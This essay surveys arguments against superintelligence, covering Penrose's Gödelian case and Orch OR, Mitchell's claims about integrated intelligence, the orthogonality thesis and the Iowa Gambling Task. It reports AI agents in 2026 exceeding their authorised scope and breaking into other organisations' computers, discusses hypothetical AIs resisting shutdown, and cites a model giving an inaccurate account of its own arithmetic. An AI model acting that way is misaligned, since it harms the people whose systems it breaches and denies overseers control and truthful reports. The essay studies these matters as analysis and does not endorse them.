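A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves two statements that contradict each other. Gödel showed in 1931 that for any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, there are some true statements about numbers that it cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see the truth of such a statement, and that the mind therefore cannot be a formal system.

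Penrose, who gives a short version of his own argument in his *Foreword* (2012) to a book on nature as computation, is concerned with proofs that a program never stops. Suppose an algorithm A contains every method that mathematicians have for finding such proofs. Given a program's number and an input, A stops only once it has proved that the program runs for ever on that input. The argument then goes as follows:

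1. If the program's number and the input are always the same, A needs only one number to work on. A is then itself one of the numbered programs, say number k.
2. Running program k on input k is therefore the same computation as using A to check whether program k runs for ever on input k.
3. If this computation stopped, A would have proved that it never stops. That is impossible if A makes no mistakes.
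4. The computation therefore runs for ever, and A never manages to prove it.

We have worked out something that A cannot, so Penrose concludes that neither A nor any other algorithm can contain all our methods.

The third step requires us to know that A is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. Penrose's formal conclusion, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), is therefore that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound procedure. This would still be true if they used an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they could not recognise as sound. Penrose rejects the second possibility because he thinks the procedures mathematicians use "ought all to be knowable".

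### Do mathematicians know that they are consistent?

Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) points out that claiming human reasoning is consistent is a different matter, just as trusting the rules of chess is different from claiming that chess players never make mistakes. Even careful logicians can be wrong about their own axioms. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about a contradiction he had found in the system on which Frege had tried to base arithmetic.

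Penrose includes this objection in his own list of criticisms. He answers that mathematicians can recognise their errors and correct them. But correcting the errors they find does not guarantee that none are left, and the argument needs that guarantee.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people have similar blind spots. Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. This does not show that Lucas's mind is inferior to everyone else's.

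People also do not know what algorithm their brains might be running. *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, an early critique of Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*, argues that a mathematician could therefore conclude only that some number k exists for which the computation never stops. Penrose has not shown that an algorithm in the mathematician's brain would be unable to reach this much weaker conclusion, so there is no contradiction. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018), which tries to repair Penrose's argument, presents a thought experiment in which an experimenter gives a person the full specification of a machine that supposedly computes everything the person says. Even then, the person could not safely assert the machine's unprovable statement without first knowing that the machine, and so the person, was consistent.

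Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he believed that human thought was superior to machines but allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning.

Gödel's theorem also places no such limit on a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Alan Turing made this point in 1947, and it applies to language models, which guess, check their work and are often wrong. The survey *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians do not find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, but disagree about where the mistake is.

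### Quantum events in microtubules

Penrose needed a physical process that no computer could simulate. Ordinary quantum randomness was not enough, because a Turing machine supplied with random numbers still cannot reliably solve the halting problem. He proposed that a superposition of two arrangements of matter collapses by itself after a certain time, and that the result follows an uncomputable rule. A future theory of quantum gravity would explain this rule.

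His theory with Hameroff, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), places these collapses in microtubules. These are hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape, with walls made of a protein called tubulin. The time before a collapse is

t = ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements. More tubulin means more energy and a quicker collapse. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give half a second for a billion tubulins. Twenty billion would take 25 milliseconds, which corresponds to a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second that many researchers link to consciousness.

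In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) explain that since 2014 the theory has also used a much shorter collapse time of 10⁻⁷ seconds, with about 10¹⁵ tubulins. A superposition is easier to maintain for so short a time, but conscious events take hundreds of milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that vibrations with slightly different frequencies combine into a slower one. For example, vibrations of 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second would produce a pulse 40 times a second. The theory is hard to test if its central time can change by a factor of 250,000. Nobody has written down the uncomputable rule either, so even proof that these collapses happen would not show that they are uncomputable.

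### How long could a superposition last?

A superposition lasts only while nothing around it records which state it is in. If the two states affect a passing molecule differently, they can no longer interfere with each other. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is why quantum computers need careful isolation.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would happen in the brain. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell. Collisions with other ions or with water would end the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even if a neuron moved only one ion, the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance in two places at once and found that the nearest ion alone would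 end the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Hagan and colleagues agree that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but reply that Tegmark modelled the wrong process in microtubules. In Orch OR, each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes whose atomic nuclei differ in position by about the width of a nucleus, roughly ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. A smaller difference affects the surroundings less, so the superposition lasts longer. With this and other corrections, they calculate that it lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Assuming that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin also shield the microtubules raises their estimate to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

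| Process | Time in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ | Tegmark |
| Superposition in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ | Tegmark |
| Superposition in a microtubule, corrected for Orch OR | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Hagan and colleagues |
| The same with shielding | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Hagan and colleagues |
| A neuron firing | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Tegmark |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 | Tegmark |

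Hagan and colleagues are right that a critic should test the theory as its supporters state it. But their corrected calculation uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin, while a collapse within half a second needs a billion of them in a shared superposition. Each extra molecule adds interactions with the surroundings that can destroy the superposition, so decoherence would probably happen much sooner than they calculate. They also object that Tegmark's formula wrongly predicts faster decoherence at lower temperatures, but *Quantum Models of Mind* claims that they made a mistake about the temperatures at which the calculation applies.

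Scott Aaronson has raised the simpler objection that people are not good at the tasks quantum computers excel at. Nobody can factor a 600-digit number in their head, for example. This is good evidence against the idea that we think with a general-purpose quantum computer. It is weaker evidence against Orch OR, because factoring would have been little use to our ancestors and Penrose proposes a different, uncomputable process.

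### Experiments with microtubules and anaesthetics

If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disturbing them, in which case a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They gave each rat the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the reflex of turning back onto its feet. After an injection of the stabilising drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds).

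The researchers doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug. But every rat had its drug-free sessions first, and rats can become tolerant of an anaesthetic they receive repeatedly. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. When they left out eight outliers, however, the confidence interval fell to 13 to 43 seconds, nearly all of which tolerance could explain. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer after about 70 days of repeated sessions.

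Ma and Wang say a later study in mice, using different drugs, broadly replicated the result. *Conscious active inference II*, a paper from the laboratory that did the rat experiment, says the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" the interaction between such drugs and isoflurane. Evidence from people is mixed. Breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more painkillers during surgery, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

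If these findings hold up, they show that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but not that quantum effects do. Microtubules also carry materials around the cell, so an anaesthetic could weaken signals between neurons simply by disrupting this transport. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with theories of consciousness that involve no quantum effects.

The evidence for quantum effects comes mostly from microtubules outside living brains. When light excites tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks, the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres, which is hard to explain without quantum effects. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shorten this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. But all these distances are shorter than one 8-nanometre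 unit of tubulin, and the effect lasts only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. In 2024 another group reported that tens of thousands of tryptophans in microtubules can emit ultraviolet light together, a quantum effect called superradiance.

Quantum effects may also help plants capture sunlight, so finding such effects in living cells does not show that they play a part in thought. The experiments that come closest to linking microtubules with thought are on living neurons in a dish. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group reports that changing the vibrations of microtubules changes how these neurons fire. Ma and Wang say that independent researchers still have to establish whether this happens in an intact brain and meets the conditions of Orch OR. They call for larger studies in several laboratories, with methods and predictions registered in advance.

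### AI mathematics as a test

Losing consciousness is different from losing an ability. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, call a system conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system. They treat the Gödelian argument as an objection about what outputs a computer can produce, and quantum theories as objections about what a mind is physically made of. Orch OR could therefore be right about experience even if unconscious computers outperformed people at everything and so met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Only the Gödelian argument implies a limit on performance, and mathematics is the obvious place to test it.

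The strongest result so far is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026, because the Lean and Mathlib communities verified it independently. Penrose's argument is about statements of this kind, since the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a particular program searching for a counterexample never stops. Claude runs on ordinary chips, so it did its share of the work by computation. Penrose could still credit Alpöge with the understanding, although by Alpöge's own account Claude was well ahead of him near the end.

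The claimed disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis is weaker evidence because it was awaiting independent review when it was reported. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are also weaker evidence, because Aaronson's explanation of them gives less assurance than a formal check would.

Even a verified proof cannot refute the strict Gödelian claim. Every theorem that Lean accepts follows from fixed axioms, so a program that listed all possible proofs, starting with the shortest, would eventually reach its proof. Penrose's claim concerns truths that any such system cannot prove. But a program can also take the step he describes. Given a formal system, it can write out Gödel's unprovable statement, add the system's consistency as a new axiom, and repeat this with the stronger system. A person who does this must also assume that the original system is consistent.

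The Riemann proof counts against the more practical idea that the best mathematics needs an understanding computers lack. A program could in principle derive nearly all the theorems that mathematicians publish from standard axioms. To support Penrose, somebody would have to show that people can reliably establish truths that no program could, and nobody has found an example.

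## Mitchell on intelligence as an integrated system

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, has a different objection to superintelligence from Penrose, who looks for something in the brain that no computer could imitate. She accepts that people may one day build thinking computers, although in 2019 she expected it to take "many decades, if not centuries". But she doubts that such a computer could have general intelligence like ours without emotions, desires and many of our weaknesses.

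Mitchell set out this view in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a 2019 newspaper essay responding to a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that has to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides the best way is to get rid of all the people. Mitchell finds this machine implausible because it would be clever enough to defeat humanity but lack common sense.

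### Four claims in the essay

Mitchell's argument contains four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | What would follow for superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Emotions, desires and a sense of self "can't easily be separated" from the rest of human intelligence | Engineers could not copy human reasoning by itself, but a machine that works differently might still be superintelligent |
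| A general AI's goals would develop along with its intelligence, as it took part in human society | A superintelligence could exist, but nobody could simply program its goals |
| Common sense, values and social judgement would temper the way it pursued those goals | A superintelligence could exist and would be less dangerous than Russell fears |
| General intelligence may be inseparable from human limitations | A machine as general as a person would share our weaknesses, so it might not greatly surpass us |

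Only the fourth claim would block superintelligence, and Mitchell admits "I can't prove it". She bases it on the view that human intelligence evolved largely to let us live in groups. Emotions and biases that look like faults may therefore make us general thinkers instead of "narrow savants".

Some shortcuts probably are unavoidable, because many problems are intractable, but a machine's shortcuts could still be better than ours.

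Mitchell's list of limitations also includes slow thinking and the need for sleep, but she gives no reason why general intelligence would require either. A machine that had all of a great mathematician's biases but thought a thousand times faster could do a year's work, about 2,000 hours, in two hours. Bostrom calls this kind of machine a speed superintelligence.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk by Mitchell, makes the point more cautiously. It warns against assuming that such features are just quirks of human design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. That is reasonable, but assuming that every such system does need them would be just as hasty, because we can't tell which features are essential from the only clear example of general intelligence we have.

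### Evidence from the body

Mitchell gives more of the evidence for her first claim in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes four mistaken assumptions that make people too optimistic about AI, the last of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. She adds "No body needed!" to one of her examples, Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain.

Mitchell draws on research into embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. Neuroscientists have found that the brain circuits used for thinking are richly connected to those that control the senses and movement. Linguists point to bodily metaphors in ordinary speech, such as "grasping" an idea or prices "rising". Mitchell concludes that human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the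 idea of a "pure rationality" separate from emotion and culture. Antonio Damasio's work on emotion and decision-making is often cited in support of the same conclusion.

This evidence is about how evolution arranged the human mind, and engineers may be able to arrange a machine differently. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, and nobody could separate the two functions without crippling the bird, but an aeroplane gets its lift from fixed wings and its thrust from engines. Mitchell herself lists how far the parts of human cognition can be separated as an open question at the end of the paper.

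Conversation has since provided a partial test. In 2021 Mitchell listed it among the things people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and chatbots without bodies now converse fluently. In a July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she said she "never would've dreamed" what training on human language and images had achieved.

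A defender of embodied cognition could answer that chatbots learn from text written by people with bodies and feelings, and that researchers have found emotion concepts inside language models. Learning from such text may well explain the chatbots' success, but it would also mean that a machine can acquire much of what a body teaches us without having one.

### Would a thinking computer add fast?

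Mitchell illustrates her fourth claim with a question from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book by Douglas Hofstadter, later her academic adviser. He asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons perform elaborate calculations all the time, but we can't use those calculations directly to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter thought this barrier between our thoughts and our neurons was useful, because a mind that could follow the activity of all its neurons would be overwhelmed. He expected an intelligent program to have the same kind of barrier between its thoughts and the circuits it runs on.

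Language models support his view to a surprising extent. A large model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every token it writes, but none of them directly adds the two numbers in a user's question, because the model does the same kinds of operation whether the question is about sums or poetry. It has to learn addition from examples, as it learns everything else.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses only the last digits to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school.

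Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic explain that the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learns addition through a separate process. It can therefore add without being able to describe accurately how it does so, much as Hofstadter predicted.

The same internal process for 6 and 9 also operates in places that don't look like sums. In one example, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal and had to work out the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the process for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the process affects the answer. However, the researchers examined a simplified substitute for the model, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

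In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The models appear to add by a "Clock" method that resembles turning a dial. On a dial with ten marks, moving nine marks on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

These improvised methods can fail. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that the tested models write a sum from left to right and look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, which produces no carry by itself, so a model that looks no further would begin its answer with 3. But 7 + 5 produces a carry, which turns the 9 into a 10, and the right answer is 402. Such errors are much more common in sums of more than two numbers.

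The type of network does not cause the difficulty. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a network of the same general type to add whole numbers. They verified its entire method, including the rare cases, and found no way to make it fail. But such a network is a narrow savant in Mitchell's sense.

A general model can get the same precision by writing out the numbers for a calculator program, which returns the exact total. If each token takes 21 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, a request of 30 tokens takes about 0.6 seconds, and the addition itself takes almost no time. Few people could type two long numbers into a calculator that quickly. The model receives only the answer, so the details of the calculation can't overwhelm it.

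Hofstadter was therefore largely right about the barrier inside the machine, but that barrier hardly limits what the machine can do. Mitchell doubted that an AI could combine general intelligence with a computer's speed and precision, but an AI can get much of that speed and precision by using a calculator.

### Do minds face trade-offs?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, also thinks that generality has drawbacks. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that no mind can be best in all of them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is worse than people at most other things. Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. "You can only have tradeoffs", he writes, and he predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people.

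If he is right, no machine will be better than humans "across the board", which is how Mitchell defined superintelligence on the radio programme Science Friday. But a trade-off implies only that a general machine will lose to specialised machines, and a superintelligent machine has to beat people. A chess program on a phone is weaker than the best program on a large computer, but it can beat the world champion.

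In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees depend on us for their survival.

Another reply is that many of the trade-offs apply only to animals. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post about Kelly's essay, lists several. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous. A brain could fit more neurons if they were smaller, but ours are already close to the size at which they would start to fire at random. A computer has none of these problems. It could also switch between ways of thinking that conflict in people, such as exact recall and loose association.

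The post also points out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which would be surprising if every gain in one ability came at the expense of another. This is weaker evidence, because the differences between people are small compared with the differences between possible designs. Computers also have trade-offs, such as the time and energy needed to move data, which Dettmers describes. According to the post, these will probably matter only far above the human level, but nobody has shown at what level they start to matter.

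One can share Kelly's doubts about general intelligence without doubting that machines could become superhuman. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether people are truly general and consider AGI a flawed concept, but the alternative they propose in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* is still superhuman. Yann LeCun, who dismissed Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived, is a co-author.

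### Can intelligence go with any goal?

Mitchell's second and third claims conflict with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources because its only final goal is to make paperclips.

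Russell agrees with Bostrom, and points out that a self-driving car won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. But this example does little to settle the question, because designers build a car to take its destination from someone else, whereas Mitchell is talking about machines that understand the world as broadly as people do.

Russell's answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks is more relevant. Brooks argued that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied that the program might understand those problems but would not treat them as problems unless its goals gave it a reason to. A good con artist understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them. Mitchell's argument requires that a machine that understands human values must come to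 share them, but she doesn't show this.

The orthogonality thesis has its own weakness, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. If developers train an AI on human writing and human approval, its abilities and goals may well develop together, as Mitchell expects. She could be right about the machines people are likely to build even if Bostrom is right that other combinations are possible.

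Loosemore (2014) makes a similar but more detailed argument than Mitchell's in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to an imagined AI that has to make people happy and does so by putting everyone on a drug. He argues that any intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, so it would be incoherent for the machine to carry on if its programmers told it that the plan was a mistake.

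Loosemore thinks these stories assume that an AI's goals are explicit statements, from which it draws rigid conclusions. He prefers a design in which many weak constraints act together, so that no single goal statement can dominate. He observes that nobody had built a human-level AI of the rigid kind, while about seven billion people had minds of the other kind.

His design might make absurdly literal behaviour less likely. But the programmers' protest is evidence only that they wanted something else. A machine that aimed to do what they wanted would stop, while one that aimed to maximise happiness by its own measure could conclude that its plan was working. Seven billion people also have minds of this design, and some of them have terrible goals.

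The psychologist Steven Pinker is as sceptical as Mitchell about the danger, but for the opposite reason. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes his claim that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". On this view, an intelligent machine has no reason to seek power unless somebody gives it that desire. Russell answers that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

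Pinker and Mitchell are both sceptics, but their arguments undermine each other. Greater intelligence would not make a machine more sensible about a badly chosen goal if Pinker is right, and developers could not rely on a highly intelligent machine to have no desires of its own if Mitchell is. Both also differ from the writers who believe that only living things can have goals.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

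Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for the danger of superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two different senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this requires general intelligence of the kind people have. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

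General intelligence, as they describe it, includes the ability to question the purpose of a task. An adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A program with only instrumental intelligence, such as the Go program AlphaGo, deals only with the board, so it poses no threat to humanity.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program called AlphaGo+++. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a program capable of these thoughts could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think any line between the two kinds of thought would be arbitrary.

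One answer is that having a thought differs from acting on it. AlphaGo+++ might consider the idea that some things matter more than Go and reject it, because its only goal is to win. People usually give up a goal because it conflicts with something else they value. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on this answer should state it openly and defend it. That is a fair demand, but meeting it would leave the orthogonality thesis intact. Müller and Cannon also accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

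Mitchell's argument is similarly ambiguous. She writes that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. If "general intelligence" means a mind like ours, this is nearly true by definition, and we learn little from it about other kinds of machine. If it means the ability to perform well at almost everything, the claim needs evidence that she does not provide.

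Mitchell can appeal to Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, which includes "general wisdom and social skills". A machine could have excellent social skills without caring about anyone, because these skills are largely a matter of predicting and influencing what people do. But many would say that a wise person has to choose good goals, and by that standard a paperclip maker would not be superintelligent, even if it could easily outwit us.

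### Uneven abilities and unauthorised actions

Mitchell's recent statements focus more on how to judge AI than on emotion or human limitations. In March 2025 she announced in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, a column for *Science* under the heading "AI learns to reason (or does it?)". The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that cognitive scientists consider intelligence "much broader than just solving tasks".

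In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell warned against assuming that a system that can do the tasks in a job can do the whole job. Her example was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. She also wondered whether success in mathematics would lead any further than Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion did in 1997.

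*Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) describes AI systems that excel at some problems but fail at similar ones, whereas a person who is good at one is usually good at the other. This unevenness is an obstacle to superintelligence, which has to be superior in virtually all domains. But it also counts against Mitchell's claim that intelligence is an integrated whole, at least as a claim about machines. Some systems prove difficult theorems but misjudge simple requests, so AI developers have at least partly separated advanced reasoning from dependable common sense, although the two may be inseparable in people.

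Some evidence also bears on Mitchell's prediction that common sense will temper a machine's goals. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Mitchell could reply that her prediction was about generally intelligent machines, and that these agents were not generally intelligent. But the agents' considerable technical skill did not make them restrained. If every such failure only proves that the machine was not generally intelligent, nothing could count against her prediction, and it would give little reassurance to people affected by such break-ins.

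## Experiments on emotion and reasoning

Some of the best-known evidence that reasoning depends on emotion comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. These patients can score normally on intelligence tests and still make disastrous decisions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio concluded that they had lost the bodily feelings that help other people choose. His theory, if correct, supports Mitchell's claim that human intelligence is hard to separate from emotion.

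### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The patient known as E.V.R. lost part of his prefrontal cortex on both sides because of a tumour. Afterwards he chose unsuitable friends and business partners and did not learn from his mistakes. Yet *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he had a perfect score on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing. His short-term memory was normal, and when researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were about as good as other people's.

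*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a review of Damasio's theory, also describes the railway foreman Phineas Gage. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his eye socket and out of the top of his skull. He survived with no obvious loss of intellect, but he began to make risky financial decisions and could not keep a job. Critics have disputed Damasio's account of this case. Later tests on other patients found that such damage changed their bodily reactions and reported feelings in response to emotional material, but not their reactions to neutral material. Damasio suspected that this emotional change caused the bad decisions.

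In Damasio's theory, a somatic marker is a bodily feeling attached to an option that steers a choice. If a woman is thinking of lending money to a friend who once cheated her, her stomach may tighten before she has worked out the risks. This makes her more likely to drop the idea and spend her time on better ones. Damasio thinks such feelings matter most in complicated and uncertain situations, where nobody could compare the costs and benefits of every option. They can influence a choice without the person noticing them. The body doesn't have to react every time, because the brain can simulate the reaction it expects. Damasio calls this the "as-if" loop.

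### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary tests did not detect E.V.R.'s problem, so Bechara and Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa designed a card game that might. Each player receives $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. Players do not know the payoffs or when the game will end.

| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result | Average per card |
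|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $1,000 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $500 | 5 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $500 | 1 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

At these rates, a player who drew 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the stake, and one who drew 100 cards from C and D would win $2,500. Choosing evenly among the four decks would leave a player with about $2,000.

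In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy people tried all the decks, preferred A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B. After a big loss they avoided the deck, as healthy players did, but returned to it a few cards later. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the result. E.V.R. played three more times over the following months without improving, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

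To test whether the patients were too attracted by rewards or indifferent to penalties, Bechara and colleagues reversed the game, so that players had to accept larger immediate penalties to get larger rewards later. The patients now seemed to be put off by the penalties, so neither explanation fitted. The researchers concluded that the patients had "myopia" for the future, meaning that they were insensitive to future consequences of any kind.

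The group then looked for the bodily signals. People sweat slightly when they are emotionally aroused, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared the skin conductance of seven patients and 12 healthy players. Both groups reacted after winning or losing money, but only the healthy players developed a reaction before they picked a card. This reaction was stronger before they chose from A or B.

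Bechara, Damasio and colleagues made the strongest claim in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They interrupted ten healthy players and six patients at regular intervals to ask what they thought was going on. They reported that the healthy players showed the anticipatory skin response, and began to favour the good decks, before they had even a hunch about which decks were good. Three of the healthy players never worked the game out but still played normally, while three of the patients did work it out and still chose badly. The Iowa group concluded that unconscious feelings guide good decisions, and that knowledge may not be enough without them. However, the samples were small, and the comparison between knowledge and performance relies on only three people in each group.

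### What the players knew

The Iowa researchers had asked players two open questions, one about what they knew and one about how they felt. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that people knew more than such questions revealed. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. A student who thought that deck A paid $100 a card, with penalties averaging $250 on five cards in ten, would be expecting

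$100 − (5/10 × $250) = −$25 per card

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had done best for the player so far. They did this because the first penalty in one of the $100 decks comes only after nine winning cards, so a player who has seen those nine has good reason to like the deck.

Most students could already identify a good deck when they were first questioned, after 20 cards. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did, perhaps because some of them were still exploring or taking risks. Apart from a few choices that looked like chance, only one student chose well without giving figures to justify the choice, and she could explain it in words. Maia and McClelland add that even in the 1997 study, the good choices players made before having any hunch were not statistically significant.

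Given these results, the game no longer provides clear evidence that feelings come before knowledge. The results do not show that conscious knowledge guided the choices, because people can give a correct explanation when asked even if they acted on something else.

The Iowa group replied in 2005 that the theory's central claim is that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people to think. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat from earlier statements, and point out that it makes the theory hard to distinguish from its rivals. If people already know which deck is best, it is unclear why they would need an emotional signal to choose it. But a player's early "knowledge" may be little more than a sense that a deck is good or bad, which would fit the weaker version of the theory quite well.

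### Does the body guide the choice?

The skin responses may instead reflect how much is at stake, and not whether the choice is wise. The bad decks in the original game also have the biggest swings between winning and losing. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the biggest swings. Players still preferred the good decks, but their skin responses were now stronger before they chose from those decks. Damasio's group answered that a marker can signal something good as well as something bad. If so, players would need some bodily signal other than skin conductance to know whether to take a card or avoid it.

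Dunn and colleagues found that other laboratories had generally reproduced the basic skin-conductance result but disagreed about whether it was related to success. In one study of 96 students, the best third of players reacted more strongly before choosing from bad decks, but the middle third learned the game without showing this difference. A Japanese study of 40 students found no connection between the size of the response and the number of risky choices, while two other studies linked stronger responses to better play.

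The patients' behaviour may also have a simpler cause. Maia and McClelland note that each card's win and penalty arrive together, so players don't need to think far ahead. Someone who cared only about the next card should still prefer decks C and D, because they are better on average. But players do have to give up a good first impression of A and B. When Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards so that A and B no longer looked good at the start, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

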